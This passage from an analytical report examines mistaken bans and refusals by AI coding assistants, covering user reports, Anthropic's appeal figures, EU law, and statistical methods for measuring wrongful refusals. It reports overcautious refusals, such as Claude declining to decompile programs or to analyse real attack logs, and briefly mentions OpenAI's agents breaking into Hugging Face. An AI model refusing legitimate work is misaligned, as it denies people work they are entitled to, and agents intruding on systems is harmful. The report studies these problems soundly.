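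The remaining cases are based on user reports. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* mentions a person who lost a four-year-old account in October after trying the tool with Codex, and a developer who received a "cyber abuse" warning in November after a security review of their own code. Claude users reported that Claude Code refused to decompile programs (turn finished software back into readable code), but not that Anthropic had closed their accounts for it.

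Some of Claude's refusals were also deliberate. 新智元 reports that Anthropic has confirmed it bars people from using Claude Code to clone games. A refusal under such a rule is not a false positive, so there is no mistake for an appeal to correct.

Users have described several unsuccessful appeals in other disputes. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026), another Chinese report, covers a group of ChatGPT account closures in early November. One subscriber said OpenAI had linked his account to another it had closed. He denied having a second account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected his appeal about an hour later. Another user belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work and protected his account with a physical security key. He suspected OpenAI had closed his account because he connected through VPN servers in different regions. OpenAI's support staff told him on a public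 forum that they could not discuss individual accounts there and referred him to the appeal form.

Claude users tell similar stories in 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). A developer on the expensive Max plan lost access on October 3 without warning. Anthropic rejected his appeal, saying he had violated its usage policy but not naming a clause. When he appealed again, it said the decision was final. Another user reported losing an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending any messages.

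Nobody outside the companies can check most of these complaints. Users know what they typed but can only guess which part led to the restriction, and those who did break the rules have reason to leave that out. The companies hold the evidence but do not discuss individual cases in public. The complaints therefore show what an unsuccessful appeal can be like, but not how many of the users whose appeals failed were innocent.

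### Anthropic's appeal figures

Anthropic publishes totals of banned accounts, appeals and reversals. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages in the table are based on the company's rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
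|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Roughly one in ten appeals to Anthropic in early 2026 succeeded. The last two columns are not error rates, so they don't show that a tenth of Anthropic's bans were mistakes, or that almost none were.

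The reversal rate for appeals covers only users who appealed. Wrongly banned users are probably more likely to appeal than users who know they broke the rules, which would make the reversal rate higher than the share of all bans that were wrong. But reviewers can also reject appeals from users who did nothing wrong, which would lower the reversal rate.

Reversals per ban leaves out every mistaken ban that nobody contested. Let *e* be the share of bans that were mistaken, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appealed, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeeded. If Anthropic never reversed a correct ban, then

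reversals / bans = *e* × *a* × *s*.

Only the left-hand side is known, and it was 0.37% in the first half of 2026. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 90% of them succeeded, *e* is about 0.8%, or 93,000 accounts. If a tenth appealed and half of those succeeded, *e* is 7.4%, or 840,000 accounts. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and Anthropic's totals are consistent with either.

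Bans also have many causes. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) attributed them to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its supported-regions policy (Anthropic, 2026). It does not break the total down by cause, so a ban for living in an unsupported country counts the same as one for a suspected cyberattack. Automated registrations could distort the ratio of reversals to bans even more. If 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to spammers who registered in bulk and never appealed, reversals would be 3% of the remaining bans, rather than 0.37% of the total.

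The jump in early 2026 is hard to explain from the outside. Compared with the previous half-year, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts. Its reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient, or it may have reversed a large batch of bans after finding a single fault. The bans and appeals counted in each half-year may also involve different users, since a user banned in June can appeal in July.

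None of these figures covers users in a restricted state, who may not even know that there is something to appeal against.

OpenAI and Google do not seem to publish comparable worldwide totals for ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives other counts for the first half of 2026, such as 620 government requests for non-content user data and 126,597 reports to an American child-protection centre. OpenAI's reports under European law cover moderation and complaints, but only for services in the EU.

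Social media companies reverse their decisions far more often. Users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* puts the rate at 39.1% for the second half of 2025, based on 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. This excludes another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes.

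Anthropic's bans are not necessarily more accurate than the social media decisions. Many of the social media decisions concern a single post, which the reviewer can reread. A ban from an AI assistant may rest on weeks of conversation, payment details or a suspected link to another account, and checking whether such evidence was misread takes longer.

### What a reviewer gets to see

An appeal can correct a record only if the reviewer can see evidence beyond the record itself. A reviewer who sees only a list of flags and a threshold can confirm that the account passed the threshold, but not that the flags were right. To find a false positive, she has to read the flagged requests, and often the unflagged ones around them. In log4j's case, those requests would presumably have shown a man working on his own television.

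Even specialised outside reviewers often fail to get this material. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes between users and online platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. In the vast majority of account suspension cases, the platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content the centre needed for an independent review. Anthropic and OpenAI may give their own staff much more, but neither has described what an appeal reviewer reads.

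Users can supply evidence themselves if they know what the accusation is. OpenAI says in *Transparency and content moderation* that it "may" notify users of its reasons when it acts against them. They can appeal by email or through its support service, and OpenAI may reassess the case based on what they add. But a security engineer who hears only that she violated the cyber policy does not know whether to explain last week's login test or last month's question about malware.

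A successful appeal may also leave part of the problem in place. OpenAI promises to reverse the enforcement action, but the flags that led to it could remain. It considers past and repeated violations when deciding on later measures, so if the old flags still count, the user is closer to another restriction than a new customer would be. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by submitting plainly unfounded notices. This is a sensible defence against spam, but it could deter someone who has already lost one appeal.

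### Proof from outside

The other way to overcome a bad record is to give the provider evidence about oneself that does not depend on its filters. OpenAI's main route for this in cybersecurity is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak Access. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide from summer 2026, it had two levels. Daybreak Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer cyber-related blocks. Daybreak Red, which required separate approval, gave access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

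Individuals could apply for Blue, so having no employer did not in itself disqualify a researcher. OpenAI required individual users to set up a physical security key by September 1, 2026. Large companies could instead go through a review of the whole organisation. OpenAI expects members to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. On a plain reading, someone's own television meets that condition.

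OpenAI may still block, slow or reroute an approved user's request if it looks high-risk, ambiguous or offensive, and the model may also decline it. Approved users who think that a clearly defensive request has been blocked can contact support. Membership of the programme does not protect users from bans. The user whose account OpenAI closed in November was a member, though the reason for his ban is unclear.

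Applicants have few remedies if verification goes wrong. OpenAI allows neither retries nor appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff can't override or explain the result. OpenAI has also withdrawn access from some individual Blue members because of a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised for what it called its error, but those it invited to verify again had to meet the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. It is unclear whether the error was in granting these members access or in withdrawing it.

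Anthropic has introduced identity checks for personal Claude accounts. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (ypyl, 2026), a short post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic began testing the checks on a limited sample in April 2026 and planned to extend them from July 8. Users whom Anthropic suspects of abuse or of being under age have to send a photo ID and a selfie through Persona, an outside service. Business customers and API users are exempt. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's help page, shows that the company also planned to ask some users for verification before they could use certain capabilities.

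Showing a passport proves a user's identity and is some evidence, though not proof, of good intent, because a person planning a crime has more reason to avoid showing one. In the earlier invented example, the provider refused anyone whose estimated chance of being a misuser was above 10%, and the flagged user's was 16.8%. If 90% of harmless users and 60% of misusers would pass an identity check, passing it lowers her figure to 11.9%, which is still over the threshold.

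Identity checks can also make a wrong record harder to escape. A banned user can open a new account with a new email address, but a face check can link that account to the banned one. This helps stop people from returning after a justified ban, but it also means that a mistaken ban could follow a harmless person for as long as the provider keeps the link.

Verification can raise the estimated risk of people who can't complete it. In the same example, 119 people had the same flag, and 99 of them were harmless. Suppose 60 of the harmless people and one misuser verify that they work in security. The provider can now serve those 61 with little worry. Of the 58 people who remain, 19 are misusers. Because almost everyone who left the group was harmless, the estimated risk for each person who remains rises from 16.8% to 33%, even though their own behaviour hasn't changed.

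The people who remain unverified probably include security students, hobbyists, freelancers between contracts, and researchers in countries whose documents the verification service handles badly. Refugees and others without valid identity papers may be unable to start the process. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published rejection rates for any of these groups, so the number who apply and fail is unknown. A provider can avoid penalizing unverified users by counting verification in a user's favor and never counting its absence against them. It would then have to keep using the old 16.8% estimate for the people who remain, although 33% is more accurate for them as a group.

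### Legal rights in Europe

European law gives users a stronger claim to reasons for a restriction and to a human reviewer than the companies' own appeal pages do. How far that law applies to AI assistants is partly unsettled.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any risk record that relates to an identifiable user. Under Article 15, the user can ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which should include flags and notes, subject to exceptions that protect other people's rights. The company normally has a month to answer. Under Article 16, the user can have inaccurate data corrected. These rights apply whether or not a machine made the final decision.

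Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

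Two parts of this test make it difficult for a restricted user to rely on, and the first is the word "solely". OpenAI uses both automated systems and people. In its 2024 report under the EU's platform rules, it described human investigators who looked for fraud and other specific harms. Article 22 does not apply if a person weighed the evidence before the company closed an account, but it can still apply if the person merely approved the machine's decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud, because it considered the human involvement little more than symbolic.

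The other difficulty is whether losing an AI assistant is significant enough. Closing an account that someone uses to earn a living might be, though a slower answer to a question about spreadsheets surely is not. In July 2024, an Amsterdam district court ruled for Danny Mekić after X made his account harder to find because an automated system had misjudged one of his posts. The court accepted that a temporary restriction on a social media account could affect him significantly, since he used it for work. This is about the closest existing case law comes to an AI assistant restricting a user, but the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere.

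The EU's Court of Justice has widened Article 22 to cover some scores. In the *SCHUFA* case, decided on December 7, 2023, a lender had refused a German woman a loan after a credit agency gave it a poor score for her. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

The ruling adds little when an AI provider scores and restricts its own users, because the score and the decision already belong to one company. It matters more when one company does the scoring and another does the restricting. If a company that builds on Azure suspended people largely because of Microsoft's abuse score, *SCHUFA* suggests that the scoring could count as the decision. Microsoft might answer that it calculates the score on its customer's behalf, so the customer is the one responsible under the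 GDPR.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the company had used and how. A copy of the algorithm would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

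A restricted user could use this ruling to ask which kinds of requests raised her risk score and whether she would have stayed under the threshold without them. "You violated our usage policy" would be a poor answer. The provider could object that a full explanation would help attackers, but it would have to persuade a regulator or judge who had seen the details. The customer's €10 contract suggests that the sums involved need not be large, although the court was deciding what she should be told, not whether the refusal was significant.

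The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, sets rules for account suspensions. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends an account because of information the user supplied must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts relied on, the rule allegedly broken, whether the company used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain for free for at least six months after each decision. Qualified staff must supervise the complaints system, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decisions are not binding.

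These duties depend on the type of service. A *hosting service* stores information at a user's request, which arguably describes an assistant that saves conversations. An *online platform* must also spread that information to the public, which a private coding session in Codex does not do. A user might therefore be entitled to reasons for a suspension but not to a complaints system. Features for sharing conversations or publishing custom chatbots fit the definition of a platform better.

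The companies accept that the law covers part of what they offer. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai and does not list them in its overview. OpenAI describes its 2025 report as a response to two provisions, one of which applies only to online platforms, so it seems to regard at least one of its features as a platform.

Classifying ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under EU law would probably not help restricted users much. The European Commission was still assessing whether to do so in April 2026, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026) and Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI publishes user numbers for ChatGPT search in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, and Brandstätter gives the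 figure as about 159 million a month in the EU, far above the 45 million at which the strictest rules can begin. Classification would require OpenAI to assess the service's risks and pay for independent audits, but the duties to give reasons and handle complaints apply to hosting services and platforms, not to search engines as such.

The EU's AI Act bans *social scoring*, which a user risk record slightly resembles. The ban has applied to both companies and governments since February 2, 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

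A provider that restricts a user's access to Claude because of what they did in Claude stays within one context. That would change if it sold its records to insurers or employers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes doing anything like this. The condition about disproportionate treatment better fits a harmless engineer who permanently loses her account over a few mistaken flags. However, the Act's preamble exempts lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, and preventing cyberattacks is such a purpose, so the ban seems unlikely to apply to an ordinary risk record, even a badly calibrated one.

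All these rights are slow to use. A data request takes a month, which is longer than most temporary restrictions last, and a court case takes years, so these rights are more useful against permanent closures. A regulator could also use them to examine a provider's whole system, which would help users who never complain.

### Moving to another provider

A user who can't correct her record can switch to another provider. One company's mistake is only an inconvenience if the next provider judges her independently, but she is excluded if the other providers make the same mistake.

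Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed the value of a second, independent opinion in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two employers choose from the same candidates, and each can use either its own evaluators or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Using the algorithm can be the better choice for each employer whatever the other does, yet the two together may hire weaker candidates than if both had used their own evaluators. This can happen because the second employer, when it uses the same ranking, repeats the first one's mistakes instead of independently reassessing the people the first one passed over.

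Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by a single company is not usually a moral wrong in itself, since the people it rejects can try another company. It becomes a moral wrong when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out of a large part of some field of opportunity. On this view, a filter that penalizes reverse engineering goes from a nuisance to an injustice if every company uses it.

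*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposes a way to measure whether different systems fail the same people. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of one means that being failed by one system does not change a person's chance of being failed by the next. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data consistently failed the same individuals more often than chance would predict, while results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed.

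An invented example shows how large the ratio can become without any shared data. Suppose that two providers each serve the same 10,000 harmless users, of whom 200 work in security. Each provider wrongly restricts 30% of the security workers and 0.2% of everyone else, or about 80 people in all. If each provider had chosen its 80 at random, the two lists would share fewer than one person on average. Even if the providers' mistakes are independent within each group, about 18 people are on both lists, nearly all of them security workers, which makes the ratio about 28.

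A user whom the first provider restricts by mistake has a 23% chance of also being restricted by the second, compared with 0.8% for harmless users in general. Switching providers would still work for most of these users in this example. It would work for none of them if both companies bought the same filter or shared their lists of suspicious users.

No one has published this ratio for AI assistants. The autumn cases suggest that it is above one, because Codex and Claude users hit blocks on the same activity within weeks of each other. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted in *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, said that every such block he had seen fell into the "cyber" category. He thinks the companies set strict filters because they are under pressure not to help criminals. If he is right, the correlation comes from a shared incentive that a new frontier competitor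 would also face.

Users also have fewer real alternatives than there are products, because many products run on a few companies' models. When OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model to refuse something, other firms' apps that use the model inherit the refusal. An account record doesn't necessarily carry over, since each developer creates its own safety identifiers. Switching to another app built on the same model may therefore help a user who was restricted because of her record, but probably not one who was refused because of the topic.

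Users who switch successfully can still lose the work saved in their old account. In a 新智元 report, one developer said his team had built more than a dozen projects in Claude to restructure its software and lost two weeks of work when the account closed. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT users have lost notes and diaries along with their accounts. Users who regularly export their work and keep a second subscription are better protected, but they have to do this before they lose access.

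Users can avoid risk scores most completely by running an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider keeps a risk record on them. Brown was buying hardware to do this and had used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. 新智元 reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, first tried Claude when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but Claude refused many requests because the attack logs looked like an attack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

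Hugging Face has the engineers and the machines to do that. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and running a large one takes a powerful computer and some skill. Koebler expects that if AI-assisted reverse engineering moves to open-weight models, the people who could gain most from it will find it harder to use. A wrongful refusal from the two leading coding agents may well end the project for someone who owns a single smart TV and wants to know what it sends to the manufacturer.

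## How can errors among refused users be measured?

To measure how often it wrongly refuses people, a provider has to estimate what would have happened if it had served them, which is a form of *counterfactual evaluation*. Appeals can't provide this measure because most refused users never appeal. The most reliable method is to serve a small random sample of the requests the provider would otherwise refuse. A provider that won't do this can still learn something from inconsistencies in its past decisions, or from answers it generates but doesn't send.

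### A random sample of refusals

Say that a filter flags 10,000 low-severity requests for refusal in a month. The provider serves a random 2% of them anyway, or 200 requests, and six prove harmful. (All the numbers in these worked examples are invented.) Each request had a 1-in-50 chance of selection, so each served request stands for 50. The six harmful ones therefore represent 6 × 50 = 300 of the 10,000, or 3%, and the other 97% would have been mistaken refusals.

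With only six harmful requests in the sample, chance could have moved the estimate a good deal. The 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, or from 140 to 640 harmful requests among the 10,000 refused. Even at the top of that range, more than nine in ten refusals would have been mistakes. The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of requests served, so a sample of 200 would give almost the same interval for a million refusals as for 10,000. If the provider served 800 requests and found the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 2.0% and 4.4%, but the provider would have served 24 harmful requests instead of six.

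Even if 97% of a filter's refusals are mistaken, it may rarely refuse a typical user's requests. If the provider also received 990,000 requests that the filter let through, nearly all of them harmless, the filter wrongly refused only about 1% of all harmless requests. The 97% figure is the better guide to how strongly a refusal counts as evidence against a user, and the 1% figure is the better guide to how often harmless users are refused.

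The general method is *inverse propensity weighting*, where the propensity is a request's chance of getting served. Let *e*(*X*) be that chance for a request with recorded details *X*. As before, *D* is 1 if the provider serves the request, and *Y* is 1 if the request is harmful. The estimated share of harmful requests among *n* is

(1/*n*) Σ *D_i* *Y_i* / *e*(*X_i*).

A harmful request enters this sum with probability *e*(*X*) and counts 1/*e*(*X*) times, so on average it counts once. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) credits the estimator to Horvitz and Thompson. Their weighting also corrects for uneven police patrols.

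The weights matter most when requests have different chances of being served. Suppose 8,000 of the requests come from accounts with clean records, and the provider serves 2% of them, or 160, of which two prove harmful. It is more cautious with the 2,000 from restricted accounts and serves 0.5%, or ten, of which one proves harmful. The weighted estimate is again 2 × 50 + 1 × 200 = 300 harmful requests, or 3% of the total. Without the weights, three harmful requests out of 170 would give a rate of 1.8%. But the provider's caution leaves it with little data on restricted accounts, so a single request supplies two-thirds of the estimate. If that request had been harmless, the estimate would have fallen to 100.

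The same sample can test a new filter before anyone uses it. The provider replaces 1/*e*(*X*) with π(*X*)/*e*(*X*), where π(*X*) is the chance that the new filter would serve the request. If a more lenient filter would serve the 6,000 least suspicious of the 10,000 requests, about 120 of the 200 sampled requests should fall in that group. If two of those 120 were harmful, the new filter would let through about 100 harmful requests, or 1.7% of the 6,000.

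These calculations treat every request as independent evidence, which overstates the precision of the estimate if a few people send most of the requests. If the 200 served requests came from 40 users, five each, and requests from the same user were strongly alike (a correlation of 0.5), the sample would carry as much information as 67 independent requests. The interval would then widen to about 0.8% to 10%. The provider's checker also makes mistakes. If it wrongly marks one in 100 harmless answers as harmful, about two of the six requests marked harmful were probably false positives.

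To learn about users instead of single requests, the provider can lift restrictions on randomly chosen accounts for a month. It can then see these users' follow-up messages and ordinary work, and compare their accounts with similar ones that stayed restricted. If the normal filter is applied to both groups and flags the restricted accounts more often, the restriction is making their records worse.

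### Adding a prediction

Inverse propensity weighting ignores the text of the 9,800 requests that the provider still refused. A *doubly robust* estimator uses it. The provider trains a model to predict the chance *q*(*X*) that a request is harmful, applies the model to all *n* requests, and uses the served ones to correct it:

(1/*n*) Σ [ *q*(*X_i*) + *D_i* (*Y_i* − *q*(*X_i*)) / *e*(*X_i*) ].

Suppose the model predicts 200 harmful requests among the 10,000. The predicted number in a random 2% sample would average four, but it is five for the 200 requests the provider served, so this sample is slightly more suspicious than average. Six of the 200 prove harmful. The estimate is therefore 200 + 50 × (6 − 5) = 250. The simpler method gives 50 × 6 = 300 because it doesn't correct for the unusual sample.

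A bad model does little damage to the estimate. If it gave every request a 10% chance of being harmful, it would predict 1,000 harmful requests in total and 20 in the sample, and the estimate would be 1,000 + 50 × (6 − 20) = 300, the same as without a model. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) explains that the result is unbiased if either the sampling probabilities or the model's predictions are accurate. A provider that drew its own random sample knows the probabilities exactly, so the main benefit of using a model is precision. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds the condition that the data used to build the predictions must be separate from the data used to correct them. Otherwise the model may have memorised the outcomes used to correct it.

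The amount of noise in the estimate depends largely on how closely the rule being evaluated resembles the one that produced the data, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021). A provider can therefore estimate the effect of slightly relaxing a filter more precisely than the effect of removing it, especially if it answers more of the requests just over the filter's threshold.

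### Why a fixed cut-off leaves nothing to reweight

Both estimators need overlap, which here means that *e*(*X*) is above zero for every kind of request. If the provider refuses everything with a risk score over 0.8, *e*(*X*) is zero for those requests, so the weight 1/*e*(*X*) is undefined and there are no served requests to weight. Giving more weight to requests that score 0.79 can't make them representative of requests that score 0.95.

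The doubly robust estimator has the same problem. Above the cut-off, *D* is always zero, so the correction disappears and only *q*(*X*) remains, which the provider has to extrapolate from requests it served.

Standard software can hide the problem. If an analyst doesn't know the true chances of service and fits a smooth curve to past decisions, the curve may assign a 1% chance to a request that was certain to be refused. The program then produces a meaningless estimate and interval. Very small chances are nearly as bad, because a request served with a chance of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 requests, so formal results often require *strict overlap*, where every chance stays above some fixed minimum.

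### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

When several people make the decisions, a request that one reviewer refuses might have got an answer from another. If the provider assigns requests to reviewers at random, their disagreements can do some of the work of a random sample. Consider two reviewers who each receive 1,000 flagged requests:

| Reviewer | Served | Harmful among served | Refused |
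|---|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | 900 | 45 | 100 |
| B (strict) | 700 | 28 | 300 |

Because the requests were assigned at random, both piles contain about the same number of harmful ones. A served 45 harmful requests and refused 100 requests in total, so her pile contains between 45 and 145 harmful requests. The number in B's pile must be in the same range. He served 28 harmful requests, so between 17 and 117 of his 300 refusals were correct, and between 61% and 94% were mistakes. This calculation assumes nothing about how either reviewer thinks, though with real data the range would be somewhat wider to allow for chance.

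An exact figure requires a stronger assumption. A served 200 more requests than B and let through 17 more harmful ones, a ratio of 17/200, or 8.5%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that this ratio equals the share of harmful requests in the whole pile if the hidden features that affect how much the reviewers differ are unrelated to the hidden features that make a request dangerous. In that case, the pile would contain 85 harmful requests and B would have refused 57 of them, so 81% of his refusals would have been mistakes.

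This condition can easily fail. If both reviewers refuse anything that looks openly malicious and differ only over doubtful cases, the 8.5% figure applies only to the doubtful cases and is too low for the openly malicious ones. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions behind exact results overly strong, and derive the tightest possible bounds for when those assumptions fail.

Their framework treats the choice of reviewer as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the decision without otherwise affecting the outcome. Random assignment helps to ensure this, but it isn't enough if reviewers also grade the answers they let through. If B marks more answers harmful simply because he is strict, the comparison mixes up his decisions with his grading, so someone other than the reviewers should grade the answers.

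Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, *contraction*, uses the same disagreements to compare a human with a model. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that it works even when decision-makers relied on information missing from the data. The evaluator ranks the 900 requests that A served by the model's risk score and removes the 200 riskiest, leaving 700, the number B served. If 12 of these are harmful, compared with 28 of the 700 that B served, the model does better at the same strictness. It also mistakenly refuses 16 fewer harmless requests than B, whatever the true number of harmful requests, because both refuse the same number and the model's refusals include 16 more harmful ones.

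Contraction can't test a model more lenient than A, since nobody knows the outcomes of the 100 requests she refused. It also assumes the model would have refused those 100. Its results are unreliable if the most lenient reviewer handled few cases.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail using the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges, among other methods. In a simulation, following an algorithm's recommendations could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The gains covered every category of crime, including violent crime, and could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities. Because these figures come from a simulation, they don't show what would happen if judges could ignore the algorithm's advice.

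The study also shows why judges' decisions are hard to evaluate. A judge may care more about violent crimes or racial inequities than about the single outcome that an algorithm predicts. Similarly, reviewer B might accept more mistaken refusals in order to stop one request about pathogens, and a count of harmful requests would not reflect his reason. Some strictness does come from error, however. Courthouse News reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

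An automated filter has no more lenient counterpart to compare it with, but a provider can create a comparison by releasing a stricter version to a random tenth of accounts before everyone else. The two versions can then be compared in place of A and B. This works only for requests that one version serves and the other refuses. If the old version refuses requests with scores above 0.8 and the new one refuses those above 0.7, the comparison shows how many requests between 0.7 and 0.8 were harmless, but it gives no information about a request at 0.95. Comparing this month's filter with last month's gives weaker evidence, because users and their requests may have changed in between.

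### Comparing users on either side of a threshold

When a restriction starts at a fixed score, researchers can compare users just above the threshold with users just below it, a method economists call *regression discontinuity*. The two groups should be much alike, except that only the first faces the restriction.

Suppose a provider restricts accounts with an estimated risk above 10% and later finds that 3% of the unrestricted accounts scoring between 9% and 10% belonged to misusers. People's intentions should not change suddenly at a score of 10%, so misusers should also make up roughly 3% of the accounts just above it. About 97% of the restrictions there would be mistaken, and the scores would overstate the risk. The provider can't use this comparison to estimate the error rate among accounts scoring 40% unless it makes an assumption about how quickly the true risk rises with the score.

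The method is more useful for measuring how a restriction affects a user's record. For the next month, the provider can run the normal filter on accounts just above and just below the threshold, including on requests it refuses. If the first group then gets two flags per 100 requests and the second gets 1.4, the restriction has probably caused the difference, perhaps because refused users reworded their questions. Using the strict filter for only one group would itself create a difference. The provider should also count how many users leave each group, since those who remain may not be typical.

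Thresholds based on a count are harder to use. If the limit is five flags, the closest group for comparison has four, and the fifth flag is itself evidence that the two groups differ. Attackers who know the limit can also distort the results by stopping at four flags, which puts more misusers just below the limit and makes the users above it look safer by comparison. Keeping the threshold secret therefore helps measurement slightly, as well as security.

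### When the log omits something important

A reviewer may refuse a request because of a detail in an attachment that the provider later deletes. The refused requests are then more dangerous than served requests whose remaining records look identical. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information produces misleading evaluations. The provider can again assume a limit on how much riskier the refused requests are, but it can't confirm that limit from the data.

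It may be easier to start with the conclusion the provider cares about, such as whether at least half of its refusals were justified, and work backwards. If 2% of served requests of a certain kind were harmful, refused requests with the same record would have to be 25 times as likely to be harmful for half of the refusals to be justified. Someone who knows what the deleted attachments usually contained may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

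Even without the missing labels, a provider can sometimes tell that a filter is worse than it needs to be. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies the *fairness-accuracy frontier*, the set of results that no other rule can improve on in every respect at once. A rule is off the frontier if another rule makes fewer errors for one group without making more for the other or treating the groups less equally.

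The paper gives a test of whether any possible set of missing labels would put the existing rule on the frontier. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how equally the groups receive each decision. If no set of labels would put the rule there, the paper constructs a single alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. A provider could therefore learn that it should change how it treats security engineers and accountants before it knows how many of each it wrongly refused.

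However, an improvement can be guaranteed only if it uses requests with at least some known labels. Under a fixed cut-off, only the served requests have them, so the test is better suited to finding harmful requests that a filter lets through than harmless ones it stops. If recorded details explain the decisions and strict overlap holds, the paper's methods can locate the frontier exactly using inverse propensity weights. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and its software and applications to real data are still in development.

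### Generating the missing answer

An AI provider that stored a refused request can still generate the missing answer, whereas a bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. In *offline replay*, the provider runs the stored conversation through the model and grades the answer without showing the user anything. This gets around the lack of overlap because it works even for requests that had no chance of being answered at the time.

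The provider first has to decide which safeguards to leave on. To measure what a restricted user lost, it should treat her request as it would an unrestricted user's, with the normal filter and normal refusals in place. For an account with GPT-6 Astra's stricter refusal boundary, this would mean replaying the user's requests with that boundary switched off and everything else unchanged. If the provider also wants to find the normal filter's own mistakes, it has to run a separate test with that filter off.

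The details of the replay can easily bias the result. A grader who knows that the user is restricted, or that the original system refused, may repeat the original suspicion. The provider should use the model version that was running at the time and generate several answers to each request, since the same model can respond safely once and unsafely the next time. It can check the replay by including some requests that it served and comparing the replayed answers with the ones users received.

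Sampling error is a minor problem here, since computing power is the main limit on how many requests the provider can replay. Grading error is a bigger one. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 refused requests would produce harmful answers. A grader that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 2% of harmless ones would report 240 + 194 = 434, or 4.3%. The provider can correct for this with the formula

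true share = (marked share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

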